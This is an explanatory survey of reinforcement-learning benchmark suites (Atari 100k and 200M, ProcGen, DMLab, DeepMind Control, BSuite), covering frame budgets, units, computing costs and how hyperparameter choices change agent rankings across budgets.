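# Reinforcement-learning benchmark suites: frame budgets, task mix, robustness tests and comparisons across suites

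## Reinforcement learning and the six benchmark suites

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number as feedback, and adjusts its behaviour to get a higher total in future, without being told which decision was right. Researchers compare learning methods on benchmark suites, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks with rules for training and scoring. Six suites have become common reference points: Atari 100k, Atari 200M, ProcGen, DMLab, DeepMind Control and BSuite.

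### The basic terms, in one Atari game

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a single piece of software through which learning programs can play dozens of games for the Atari 2600 home console. In one of these games, Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots at enemies, picks up swimmers and has to surface before the air runs out.

The agent is the program that learns to play. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, here the game running in an emulator. At each moment the agent receives an observation, which is one screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The emulator produces one screen per tick, or frame, and runs at 60 frames a second. The agent responds with an action, one of the joystick's 18 inputs (nine stick positions, each with or without the button). The reward is the change in the game's score since the last frame,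 so it is often zero. An episode is one playthrough, from the reset to the end of the game.

A policy is the agent's rule for assigning a probability to each action, given what it has observed. A single screen is a poor basis for choosing an action because a still image doesn't show which way a torpedo is moving. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore gave their agent the last four frames together, and many later agents do the same.

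The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. In training, later rewards usually count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) set γ to 0.997 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, so a point 333 steps ahead counts for about 37% of a point now. The published score is normally the undiscounted sum. Researchers train agents on the discounted sum because agents have generally played better that way, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

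Seaquest shows why the sum of rewards matters more than the next reward. Collecting a swimmer and returning to the surface takes far longer than a second. Bellemare and colleagues tried two search programs that used the emulator to look ahead. One examined every possible sequence of inputs, so it looked only about a third of a second ahead and scored 288. The other followed the promising sequences further and scored 5,132.

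A high return does not always mean good play. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human would take to be the aim. In the 2012 experiments, one of the best policies in Tennis was to do nothing, because an agent loses no points if it never really plays.

### What the games stand in for

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) distinguish a researcher using a benchmark from an engineer who has a simulator of one particular robot. The engineer wants a policy that will run on that robot. The researcher wants to know whether a method for producing policies is any good. Hardly anyone needs a program that plays Seaquest, so the researcher treats such games as a proxy for other problems that are harder to specify. The paper therefore defines a benchmark as software or data, guidelines for its standard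 use, and performance measures, fixed in advance, for ranking algorithms.

The suites compare learning algorithms, and the trained player is a by-product. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) illustrates this with the early Atari work, which used the same network design and training procedure for every game, yet a network trained on one game could not play another well. Researchers usually train a new copy of the agent on each task and then average the results in some way.

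Bellemare and colleagues chose games because they wanted tasks varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems met in practice, and made by an independent party, so that experimenters could not, even unconsciously, build tests to suit their own methods. Old console games meet the last condition very well because their designers made them for human customers. It is harder to say whether they resemble practical problems. Voelcker and colleagues complain that reinforcement-learning researchers rarely check whether a benchmark represents the problems they care about.

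### The six suites

The two Atari suites use the same games. The 2012 experiments covered 55 of them and measured training in episodes. By the time Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) published *IMPALA*, the usual test was 57 games with 200 million frames of training on each, a format called Atari 200M. It is meant to measure how well one method can do across many games when experience is plentiful.

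Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), from Google Brain and several partner institutions, introduced Atari 100k in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. They observed that people learn these games in minutes, while some of the best agents of the day needed the equivalent of weeks of play. To see which methods learn quickly, they selected 26 games and limited agents to 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play.

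ProcGen, which OpenAI introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), is a suite of 16 new Atari-style games for which an algorithm generates fresh levels. OpenAI built it out of concern that Atari agents might be memorising the nearly identical situations they meet repeatedly, which their scores would not reveal. The suite is meant to measure how fast agents learn and how well they cope with levels they have not seen.

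DMLab is a set of 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world that DeepMind built on the engine of the shooter game Quake III Arena. The agent has a first-person view, so most of its surroundings are out of sight at any moment. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) presented the platform as a tool for research on navigation, planning and learning from raw images. Espeholt and colleagues added the 30-task set in 2018.

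DeepMind Control tests physical movement in a physics simulator, with tasks that range from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. In *DeepMind Control Suite*, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) wanted a counterpart to the Atari games for problems where actions vary by degree, such as how hard to turn a joint. The agent normally receives measurements such as positions and velocities, but researchers also run the suite with camera images instead. *V-Simba* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark, with tasks that range from 3 state variables and 1 action variable to 223 state variables and 38 action variables. The paper leaves out the easy tasks because they are no longer difficult enough to be worth running.

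BSuite, a third suite from DeepMind, differs from the others in being a collection of small diagnostic experiments that each isolate one ability. In its memory experiment, the agent sees a single bit at the start, waits a set number of steps, and must then repeat the bit. The experimenter lengthens the wait until the agent fails. Osband, Doron and colleagues, who presented the suite in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), compare it to MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits on which image-recognition researchers try out ideas, and write that it is not a leaderboard to climb. Hafner and colleagues nonetheless report a new best result on it.

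The task counts below are those of Hafner and colleagues, who ran one agent on all six.

| Suite | Tasks | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 200M | 57 | Game screen | One of up to 18 joystick inputs |
| Atari 100k | 26 | Game screen | One of up to 18 joystick inputs |
| ProcGen | 16 | Colour image, 64 × 64 pixels | One of 15 inputs |
| DMLab | 30 | First-person colour image, with written instructions in some tasks | Combinations of moving, looking, jumping and tagging |
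| DeepMind Control | 18 from measurements, 20 from images | List of measurements, or camera image | One or more numbers between −1 and 1 |
| BSuite | 23, in 468 configurations | Mostly a few numbers or a small grid | One of a few choices |

Agents that work by scoring every action on a fixed list cannot run without changes on DeepMind Control, which has no such list.

### The agents, and learning with or without a model

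Six agents appear repeatedly in results on these suites. Four are model-free, meaning they learn what to do directly from experience, without predicting what the environment will do next.

DQN, an agent developed by Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, uses a neural network to estimate the return that would follow each possible action, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves its estimate for the chosen action towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate for the new situation. Rainbow (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) adds six later improvements to DQN. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these improvements as repairs to different faults, some more valuable than others. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed either the preferential replay of informative memories or the use of rewards from several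 steps at once.

PPO, from OpenAI, adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from estimates of return. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed it to reuse each batch of experience for several rounds of updates (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). It has become the usual baseline because it is simple. DeepMind designed IMPALA for scale. Many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, and the system handles up to 250,000 frames a second.

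The remaining two, MuZero and DreamerV3, are model-based. Each learns a model of the environment, a network that predicts what follows from an action, and uses the predictions to choose or practise actions without playing them out in the real game.

Kaiser and colleagues devised Atari 100k for SimPLe, an agent that trains mostly inside a predicted version of the game. SimPLe first plays the real game and records it. It then trains a video-prediction network on the recording to produce the next frame and reward from four frames and an action. Next it improves its policy by playing the predicted game, then returns to the real one to collect more data. Over 15 rounds, the agent took about 15.2 million steps in the predicted game and roughly 100,000 in the real one. Prediction errors build up because each predicted frame depends on earlier ones. To limit this, Kaiser and colleagues restarted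 the predicted game from a recorded real situation, typically every 50 steps.

MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), learns a model that predicts only what planning requires: the reward, the likely good moves and the expected return. It does not predict images. Before choosing each action in an Atari game, MuZero uses this model to search possible futures, running 50 simulations. DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, instead trains its policy in advance on short sequences that its model generates, so it can act without searching.

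A model lets an agent get more practice from each real frame, but it requires extra computation, and the agent may practise on the model's mistakes. The results in these papers suggest that using a model is often worthwhile, but not always. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with a model-free one and removed the search, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score, though this comparison covers only one game. But when other researchers retuned Rainbow, a model-free method, for small amounts of experience, it matched the model-based SimPLe, with each method winning 13 of the 26 games.

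### Three choices behind every score

Designers of a benchmark suite must decide how much experience an agent may have, which tasks to include, and what varies between episodes. One of the two Atari suites allows 500 times as much experience as the other on the same games. Tasks across the suites include mazes, pole-balancing and remembering one bit. The original Atari emulator has no randomness, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of inputs. Remedies include sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous input, and ProcGen's generated levels.

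Small differences in design can strongly affect results. Voelcker and colleagues trained the same three algorithms 30 times on each of two versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one from DeepMind Control and the other from OpenAI's older Gym collection. In the Gym version, two model-based algorithms did as well as a popular model-free one, or better. In the DeepMind version, they earned no reward, while the model-free algorithm earned some. The DeepMind robot has an extra joint, and its episodes continue after a fall. The longer episodes do not explain the whole result, since two of the three algorithms scored about the same in Gym when the researchers let episodes continue after a fall there too.

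If swapping one hopping robot for another can change how algorithms rank, then combining results from six suites with different budgets, tasks and sources of randomness may well not show which agent is better overall.

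## What a frame budget counts

A frame budget is the number of frames an agent may experience in training before researchers score it. Suites state their budgets in different units, so the numbers can't always be compared directly. For example, the 200M in Atari 200M is a number of frames, while the 100k in Atari 100k is the number of decisions the agent makes.

### Frames and agent steps

Many papers call a frame (one tick of the simulator) an environment step, and both names appear in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the 2025 journal version of the DreamerV3 paper. In Atari work the agent usually doesn't choose a new action on every frame. It picks an action, and the emulator holds that action for a fixed number of frames, called the action repeat or frame skip. One decision is an agent step, so:

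agent steps = frames ÷ action repeat

Atari agents usually repeat each action for 4 frames, so they make 15 decisions per second of play. According to Machado and colleagues, skipping frames simplifies the learning problem and speeds up execution.

Atari 100k allows 100,000 agent steps, or 400,000 frames. At 60 frames a second that is 1.85 hours of play, which papers tend to round to two. Atari 200M allows 200 million frames, or 50 million agent steps, which is about 38.6 days of continuous play. The larger budget is 500 times the smaller, not 2,000 times as the names suggest, because "100k" counts agent steps and "200M" counts frames.

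The conversion between frames and agent steps also affects discounting. DreamerV3 discounts rewards by the agent step, so the action repeat changes how much game time a given discount covers. In an Atari game, a reward 333 steps ahead is 22 seconds away with an action repeat of 4, but less than 6 seconds away with no repeat.

Specialists get this wrong too. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) complain about the "frustratingly confusing nomenclature" in a footnote to *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, then make a conversion error. They equate 200 million frames with 500,000 agent actions, but dividing by 4 gives 50 million. The error seems not to have affected their own experiments, which used smaller budgets. But a reader who trusted it would think that Atari 200M allows only five times as much experience as Atari 100k.

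### Why researchers count frames

Machado and colleagues object to measuring training in episodes, as the first Atari experiments did. Episode length varies between games, and in many games a better player survives longer. An agent that learns a good policy early therefore collects more experience than a slower learner over the same number of episodes, which may exaggerate the difference between them. Measuring training in frames avoids this problem.

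They also want the count to include skipped frames, because an agent's designer chooses how often it acts. Action repeats of 4 and 5 are both common on Atari. If two agents with these repeats each take 100,000 steps, the one with a repeat of 5 sees 500,000 frames, or 2.3 hours of play, a quarter more than the other. With a budget of 400,000 frames, both see the same amount of play, but the agent with a repeat of 5 makes only 80,000 decisions. A frame budget seems fairer, since a designer who picks a longer repeat has to accept fewer decisions.

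Exactly when training stops matters less, at least when the budget is large. The DQN team stopped training at the last permitted frame in its 2015 experiments, while other researchers let the agent finish its current episode, which typically adds a negligible number of frames. It could add many on Atari 100k, because an Atari episode can in principle last 432,000 frames, or two hours, which is longer than the whole budget. For that reason, Hafner and colleagues ran one copy of the game at a time on Atari 100k instead of their usual 16 in parallel, which would have had about seven minutes of play each.

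### The budgets in the same units

The table converts the budgets that Hafner and colleagues used for DreamerV3. Each figure is for one run (one complete training of an agent) on one task.

| Suite | Frames | Action repeat | Agent steps | Agent steps, as a multiple of Atari 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | 400,000 | 4 | 100,000 | 1 |
| DeepMind Control, from measurements | 500,000 | 2 | 250,000 | 2.5 |
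| DeepMind Control, from images | 1 million | 2 | 500,000 | 5 |
| DMLab | 100 million | 4 | 25 million | 250 |
| ProcGen | 50 million | 1 | 50 million | 500 |
| Atari 200M | 200 million | 4 | 50 million | 500 |
| BSuite | Set in episodes | 1 | Varies by experiment | Varies |

ProcGen's budget has a quarter as many frames as Atari 200M's but the same number of agent steps, because a ProcGen agent chooses an action on every frame. DMLab's budget has twice as many frames as ProcGen's but half as many agent steps, so the suites rank differently by frames than by agent steps.

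Frames and agent steps are good units for comparing two agents on the same suite. Across suites they give only a rough idea of scale, because they don't measure how much an agent can learn from each suite. Consecutive frames of an Atari game are nearly identical, so 200 million of them contain far fewer than 200 million separate situations. How much a ProcGen game changes from one frame to the next depends on how its designers wrote it.

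Several of the budgets in the table are also conventions that other researchers don't always follow. Earlier papers compared agents on ProcGen at various budgets, and Hafner and colleagues chose 50 million frames because of the compute needed for a suite with no action repeat. On DMLab, some earlier agents trained for 10 billion frames, 100 times the figure in the table. DreamerV3 took 2.9 days on one GPU to train for 100 million frames, so at the same rate 10 billion frames would take 290 days per task.

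The budget for DeepMind Control has changed between versions of a single paper. The DreamerV3 preprint allows 500,000 frames on 18 tasks when the agent works from measurements, while the journal version allows 1 million frames on 20 tasks. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) still gives the budget as 500,000. A score on DeepMind Control therefore means little without the frame budget.

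### BSuite's budget in episodes

Osband and colleagues set BSuite's budget in episodes, the unit that Machado and colleagues advise against, so the number of agent steps depends on how long each episode lasts. Most of the basic experiments run for 10,000 episodes, and several others run for 1,000.

In the Deep Sea experiment, the agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and moves down one row per step. Each episode takes as many steps as the grid has rows, so 10,000 episodes give the agent 100,000 steps on a grid of 10 rows and 500,000 on a harder grid of 50. The usual objection to counting episodes, that quick learners get extra steps, mostly doesn't apply here because every episode on a given grid has the same length. It could still apply to the pole-balancing experiments, if dropping the pole ends the episode.

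For the experiment in which the agent must remember one bit, the main text of the BSuite paper gives 10,000 episodes, but the appendix gives 1,000. At the longest wait, 100 steps, these come to 1 million and 100,000 agent steps respectively. According to the code page, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, the software stores an episode count for each environment, so users can run exactly that many instead of choosing between the two figures.

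### How much an agent trains on each frame

A frame budget limits experience. It doesn't limit how much an agent may do with that experience, and agents differ enormously in this.

DreamerV3 stores what it experiences in a replay buffer and trains on batches from that store. A batch holds 16 sequences of 64 time steps each, 1,024 time steps altogether. After working through a batch, the algorithm adjusts the weights of its neural networks once, and this adjustment is a gradient step. The replay ratio is the number of stored time steps the agent trains on for each new one it collects. Here a time step means an agent step, so the action repeat enters the conversion to frames:

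gradient steps per frame = replay ratio ÷ (time steps per batch × action repeat)

On Atari 200M, Hafner and colleagues set the replay ratio to 32. That gives 32 ÷ (1,024 × 4) gradient steps per frame, or one every 128 frames. Over 200 million frames, the agent takes about 1.56 million gradient steps.

On Atari 100k the ratio is 128, which gives one gradient step every 32 frames and 12,500 steps in total. The agent trains four times as much on each frame as it does on Atari 200M, which makes sense when experience is scarce, but it takes 125 times fewer gradient steps overall.

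More training on the same frames seems to help. Hafner and colleagues varied the replay ratio on one DMLab task and on Crafter, another game benchmark, and found that DreamerV3 needed less experience to learn successful behaviour when the ratio was higher. Larger networks, tested from 12 million to 400 million parameters, had the same effect. The evidence covers only two tasks, but it suggests that a laboratory with more processors can get a better score from the same number of frames.

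The budget also excludes practice inside a learned model, such as the millions of steps SimPLe takes in predicted games. DreamerV3 practises on predicted sequences of 15 steps that start from situations in its replay buffer. If it starts one from every time step in each batch, it takes about 192 million predicted steps during an Atari 100k run.

### Computing time under the same budget

Sample efficiency is how well an agent performs for a given amount of experience. It is easy to mistake for cheapness, and Atari 100k shows why that is wrong. Hafner and colleagues converted the computing time of six methods to days on one Nvidia A100 processor, and the results range from 0.1 to 5 GPU days:

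| Method on Atari 100k | GPU days |
|---|---|
| SPR (model-free) | 0.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.1 |
| TWM (learned model) | 0.4 |
| EfficientZero (learned model with search) | 0.6 |
| IRIS (learned model) | 3.5 |
| SimPLe (learned model) | 5.0 |

All six methods had the same 400,000 frames per game. IRIS used more computing time on its two hours of Atari than DreamerV3 used on a DMLab task with 250 times as many agent steps. More computing time did not reliably bring higher scores. SimPLe used the most of the six and had the lowest average score, 33% on a scale where random play is 0% and a reference human player is 100%. DreamerV3 reached 125% with a fiftieth of SimPLe's computing time.

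More recent timings show smaller differences. Mete and colleagues timed four agents on Ms. Pac-Man under the Atari 100k budget, using a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. DreamerV3 took 115 minutes, close to the 111 minutes that the budget's 400,000 frames last at normal speed. STORM, another agent with a learned model, took 170 minutes. Adding Mete and colleagues' training objective, which biases the learned model towards rewarding outcomes, raised the times to 138 and 178 minutes. They call the increase marginal, though for DreamerV3 it was 20%.

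The number of gradient steps explains some of the differences in training time between suites. DreamerV3 took 16.1 GPU days on a ProcGen game and 7.7 on an Atari 200M game, although ProcGen has a quarter of the frames. Both budgets contain the same number of agent steps, but the replay ratio was 64 on ProcGen and 32 on Atari. The agent therefore took about 3.1 million gradient steps on ProcGen, twice as many as on Atari, and needed roughly twice the time.

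The version of PPO that Hafner and colleagues ran has a replay ratio of about 3, because it makes three passes over each batch of experience. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* reports that PPO runs about ten times faster than DreamerV3 does at a replay ratio of 32, and about as fast when the two ratios are equal.

Training time also depends on what the agent observes. In the same paper, TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, took 1.3 days to train on DeepMind Control from measurements and 8 days from images, with the same tasks and the same budget of 1 million frames.

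BSuite comes closest of the six suites to limiting computation. Osband and colleagues aimed for each experiment to finish within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor, and a full evaluation of their DQN agent cost less than $6 at August 2019 prices. But this was only a design goal, and researchers can run much heavier agents on the suite. DreamerV3, with 200 million parameters and a replay ratio of 1,024, used half a GPU day.

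Limiting frames still makes sense because a frame count is the same on every machine, while a limit in hours would favour whoever had the newest processors. Experience is also slow and expensive to collect in some of the problems that the suites stand in for, such as training a physical robot. Simulated experience is fast and cheap to collect, though, and at its top speed IMPALA would process 200 million frames in about 13 minutes.

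Computing time, though, may be the limit that matters to a researcher choosing a suite. One run of DreamerV3 on each of the 57 games of Atari 200M takes about 440 GPU days in total, and Hafner and colleagues ran each game five times. One run on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k takes less than three GPU days in total.

### The experience spent on tuning

The budget also covers only the run that produces the score. Before that run, researchers often train the agent many times to choose its hyperparameters (settings of the learning algorithm, such as the learning rate), and those frames don't count against the budget.

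Testing hyperparameter settings can take many frames that the budget doesn't count. Obando-Ceron and colleagues varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents on the 26 games of Atari 100k, which took 108,000 training runs. Even if every run had stopped at 400,000 frames, that would be 43 billion frames, or almost 23 years of continuous play. An ordinary paper would need far fewer, since theirs was a study of hyperparameters. But an agent that learns a game from "two hours of play" may use settings that were chosen after other copies of it had played the same game for thousands of hours.

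## How the size of the budget changes which agent wins

An agent that learns quickly may then stall, while a slower one keeps improving and overtakes it. A suite with a small frame budget therefore mostly rewards fast learning, or sample efficiency. A larger budget comes closer to measuring final performance, which is the score an agent reaches once more experience stops helping.

A learning curve plots an agent's score against the number of frames it has trained on. Researchers can use these curves to compare agents' scores at a given frame budget, or how many frames each agent needed to reach a given score.

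In the scores that Hafner and colleagues list, PPO overtakes DreamerV3 in the game Road Runner as the budget grows. DreamerV3 scored 19,230 after 400,000 frames and PPO scored 602, but after 200 million frames DreamerV3 had 150,402 and PPO had 423,995. DreamerV3 led at both budgets on 24 of the 26 games that the two Atari suites share, and the only other reversal, in Freeway, involved margins of one or two points. The comparison is imperfect because DreamerV3 trains more on each frame at the small budget and the two suites have slightly different rules. Still, a ranking at one budget can hold at another, though confirming this requires testing both.

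### SimPLe, Rainbow and Data-Efficient Rainbow

A comparison at a small budget can mislead if an agent was tuned for a larger one. In an early Atari 100k study in 2019, Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, then the state of the art. They retuned Rainbow first because researchers had rarely tested older agents on so little experience, but they tuned it for 1 million agent steps, ten times the test's budget.

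SimPLe won clearly at 100,000 agent steps. On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to match SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as much.

Three months later, *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) explained why this result was surprising. Rainbow trains repeatedly on the experience in its replay buffer. For the situations it contains, the buffer works like a perfect model because it returns exactly what happened next, whereas a learned model makes mistakes. An agent that uses its model only to generate practice from situations it has already met should therefore learn no better than one that replays the real experience. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected models to help more in other uses, such as planning ahead from a situation the agent has never seen.

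They tested the idea with Data-Efficient Rainbow, or DER, which is the same algorithm with settings chosen for 100,000 agent steps. Two of the changes matter here:

- The update period, which is the number of agent steps between gradient steps, went from 4 to 1.
- The update horizon, which is the number of real rewards the agent adds up before relying on its own estimate of the rest, went from 3 to 10.

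DER trains on batches of 32 stored steps, so an update period of 1 gives it 3.2 million replayed steps over the run, compared with the 800,000 that the old period would have given. SimPLe trained on almost five times as many steps as DER, according to *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021). Van Hasselt and colleagues reported that DER still outscored SimPLe, with less experience and less computation.

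DER's win over SimPLe was based on results from SimPLe's first preprint, which Kaiser and colleagues later improved. Against the improved results, DER and SimPLe each won 13 games. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, separately retuned Rainbow and also found no clear winner between it and SimPLe. SimPLe made almost four times as many network updates as this version of Rainbow, even without counting those that trained its video model. Kielak credits the extra updates with gains that had seemed to come from the learned model.

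So SimPLe originally beat Rainbow mostly because of Rainbow's settings, and that comparison gave little evidence about whether learning a model helps. Obando-Ceron and colleagues write that one could argue researchers had tuned Rainbow too closely to the 200-million-frame budget and DER too closely to the small one.

### Do good settings carry over to a larger budget?

To find out how common the problem is, Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran their 108,000-run study of hyperparameters at budgets of 100,000 agent steps (400,000 frames) and 40 million frames, which is 100 times as much experience. They tested DER and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN also tuned for Atari 100k, with five runs per game for each version.

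They stopped at 40 million frames rather than 200 million to save computing time. A run took two to four hours at the small budget and one to two days at the large one. For the same reason, they tried fewer values at the large budget than at the small one, picking the most informative ones by hand.

Their consistency score measures how much the ranking of a hyperparameter's values changes from one condition to another. The calculation begins with the interquartile mean of the human-normalised scores for each value. This is the average of the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme games can't dominate it. Each mean has a 95% confidence interval, and the researchers sort the values by the upper ends of these intervals. They then adjust the ranks where intervals overlap. In their own example, a hyperparameter has five possible values:

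| Value | Confidence interval | Position after sorting | Positions it overlaps, including its own | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 to 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 250 to 350 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 200 to 300 | 3 | 2 to 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 110 to 220 | 4 | 3 to 4 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 30 to 70 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The final rank is the average of the first and last positions that the interval overlaps. If all the intervals overlap, every value gets the same rank, which makes chance differences between runs less likely to look like a change in the ranking.

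The next step is to repeat this for each condition, such as each budget, and find how far each value's rank moves. For a hyperparameter with m values:

score = average over the m values of (highest rank − lowest rank) ÷ (m − 1)

Suppose three values of a hyperparameter rank 1, 2 and 3 at the small budget and 3, 2 and 1 at the large one. Their ranks move by 2, 0 and 2. Dividing each move by 2 gives 1, 0 and 1, which average to a score of 0.67. Even this complete reversal doesn't score 1, because the middle value keeps its rank. A score of 0 means the ranking stayed the same, and a high score suggests that researchers should tune the hyperparameter again when conditions change.

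The best settings mostly did not carry over from the small budget to the large one. Several of them reversed:

| Hyperparameter | 100,000 agent steps | 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's epsilon | Best below 0.00015 | Best at 0.015 |
| Update period | 1 is best, 6 does poorly | 6 is much better than 1 |
| Update horizon | Best around 10 | Lower values are best, down to 1 for DER |
| Width of the image-processing layers | A quarter of the usual width is worst | A quarter of the usual width is best |
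| Layer normalisation (rescaling the signals within a layer) in the later layers | Worse than no normalisation | Best of the options |

Adam's epsilon and the update period needed retuning most. Adam is the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, and epsilon is a small constant in its formula, used mainly to prevent division by numbers close to zero. Obando-Ceron and colleagues were therefore surprised that its best value rose more than a hundredfold, and they don't have a full explanation.

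The effect of the update period is easier to explain. An agent that updates once every 6 steps takes only about 17,000 gradient steps in an Atari 100k run, which is probably too few, and about 1.7 million in the longer run. Updating at every step of the longer run would take 10 million gradient steps, and that much training on the same experience may hurt performance.

There is some evidence of such harm even at the small budget. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried one, two, four and eight gradient steps per agent step on four Atari games. More training kept helping in Bank Heist, but the lower settings worked best in Breakout. Heavier training also made a few of the network's weights grow far larger than the rest, which may leave the network less able to adapt.

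The choice of update horizon trades off two kinds of error. A long horizon relies on rewards the agent received, which helps while its estimates are poor, but the sum of many rewards varies more by chance. As the estimates improve, a shorter horizon may become the better choice. In Gopher, for example, DER scored about 28 times as much at 40 million frames with a horizon of 1 as with its default of 10.

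The study ranks settings rather than agents, but the distinction is small, since Rainbow and DER count as separate agents even though they differ only in their settings. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only two agents, both of which descend from DQN and had already been tuned for the small budget.

Hyperparameter settings carried over fairly well between these two agents at the same budget, and least well between games. With DrQ(ε) at 40 million frames, for example, a batch size of 4 was best for four games and worst for nearly all the others. The consistency score may exaggerate how poorly settings carry over between games, because it uses the largest change in rank across all the conditions, which will tend to be greater across 26 games than across two budgets or two agents.

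### DMLab at three budgets

Hafner and colleagues list IMPALA's DMLab scores at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion frames, which directly shows the effect of the budget. Their table also includes R2D2+, another agent built for large-scale training. The scores are human-normalised percentages, capped at 100% on each task and averaged over the 30 tasks.

| Agent | 100 million frames | 1 billion frames | 10 billion frames |
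|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 31.0 | 66.3 | 85.1 |
| PPO | 35.9 | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | 71.4 | – | – |
| R2D2+ | – | – | 85.4 |

At 100 million frames, DreamerV3 leads by a wide margin and PPO is slightly ahead of IMPALA. At 10 billion frames, IMPALA and R2D2+ have nearly the same score. These are the only comparisons between agents with equal experience. IMPALA's 85.1 is higher than DreamerV3's 71.4, but IMPALA had 100 times as much experience. Without a longer run of DreamerV3, nobody can tell which has the better final performance.

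The scores can be used to compare how much experience each agent needs. IMPALA scored 66.3 at 1 billion frames and 85.1 at 10 billion, so it presumably passed DreamerV3's score of 71.4 between those two budgets. DreamerV3 therefore reached that score with 10 to 100 times less experience. Hafner and colleagues describe this as a gain in data efficiency of more than 1,000%.

The gain is an average over very different tasks. DreamerV3 at 100 million frames scored higher than IMPALA at 1 billion on 16 of the 30 tasks, lower on 12, and the same on 2. IMPALA's progress was also uneven. In a visual search task, it scored 0 at both 100 million and 1 billion frames, then 80 at 10 billion, so it would have seemed unable to learn the task if testing had stopped at 1 billion. In another task, selecting the object that doesn't match, its score rose from 4.0 to 63.2 and then fell to 39.0.

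Hafner and colleagues point out that the older agents were not designed for data efficiency. IMPALA's scores also come from another team's learning curves, so the figure for 100 million frames is probably an early point in a much longer run. An IMPALA agent tuned for 100 million frames might well score higher than 31.0, just as Rainbow improved when van Hasselt and colleagues retuned it. But it would have to more than double that score to match DreamerV3, so tuning probably doesn't explain all of DreamerV3's lead at this budget.

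### Reporting scores at several budgets

Machado and colleagues recommend that researchers report Atari scores at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, instead of only at the end of training. A single run of 200 million frames provides all four scores, so this requires no extra training. Readers can see whether one agent leads throughout or another overtakes it. A group that has the compute for only 50 million frames can also compare its agent fairly with earlier agents.

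Even 10 million frames is 25 times the Atari 100k budget, so the four scores reveal little about very fast learning.

Reporting scores at four points in training also doesn't solve the problem of tuning. An agent has the same settings at all four points, and its designers have usually chosen them for the last one, 200 million frames. An agent tuned for 10 million frames might have scored much better at that point.

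Papers could state the budget for which each agent was tuned, including the older agents in the comparison. Retuning every agent at every budget would be the most thorough approach, but it would take many times more compute. Kaiser and colleagues stated the tuning budget for Rainbow, so readers could notice the mismatch. Hafner and colleagues present DreamerV3 as an agent with fixed settings, but even they choose its replay ratio to fit each suite's budget.

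### The two Atari suites in late 2026

Three papers from 2026 report results on all 26 Atari 100k games, while the newest paper with a large frame budget covers only ten games. An interquartile mean of 1 equals the reference human player's performance.

| Paper | Frames per game | Games | New agent | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, January | 400,000 | 26 | EASimulus | 1.004 |
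| Chen and colleagues, August | 400,000 | 26 | Unnamed | 1.070 |
| Feigenbaum and colleagues, November | 400,000 | 26 | MeanQ-BBF | 0.96 |
| Lintunen and Machado, October | 200 million | 10 | Wayfarer | 0.65 |

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is still the agent to beat on Atari 100k. It is a model-free agent from 2023 that uses a large network and resets parts of it during training. In Chen and colleagues' list of 12 agents, their own has a slightly higher interquartile mean than BBF (1.070 against 1.045) but a lower ordinary mean (1.799 against 2.247). Which of the two leads therefore depends on how much weight the highest-scoring games get.

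In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates. The combined agent, MeanQ-BBF, scored 0.96, compared with 0.84 for BBF, with five runs per game. MeanQ-BBF won 15 of the 26 games and took about eight times as much computing time as BBF. Making BBF's network five times wider instead lowered its score to 0.72.

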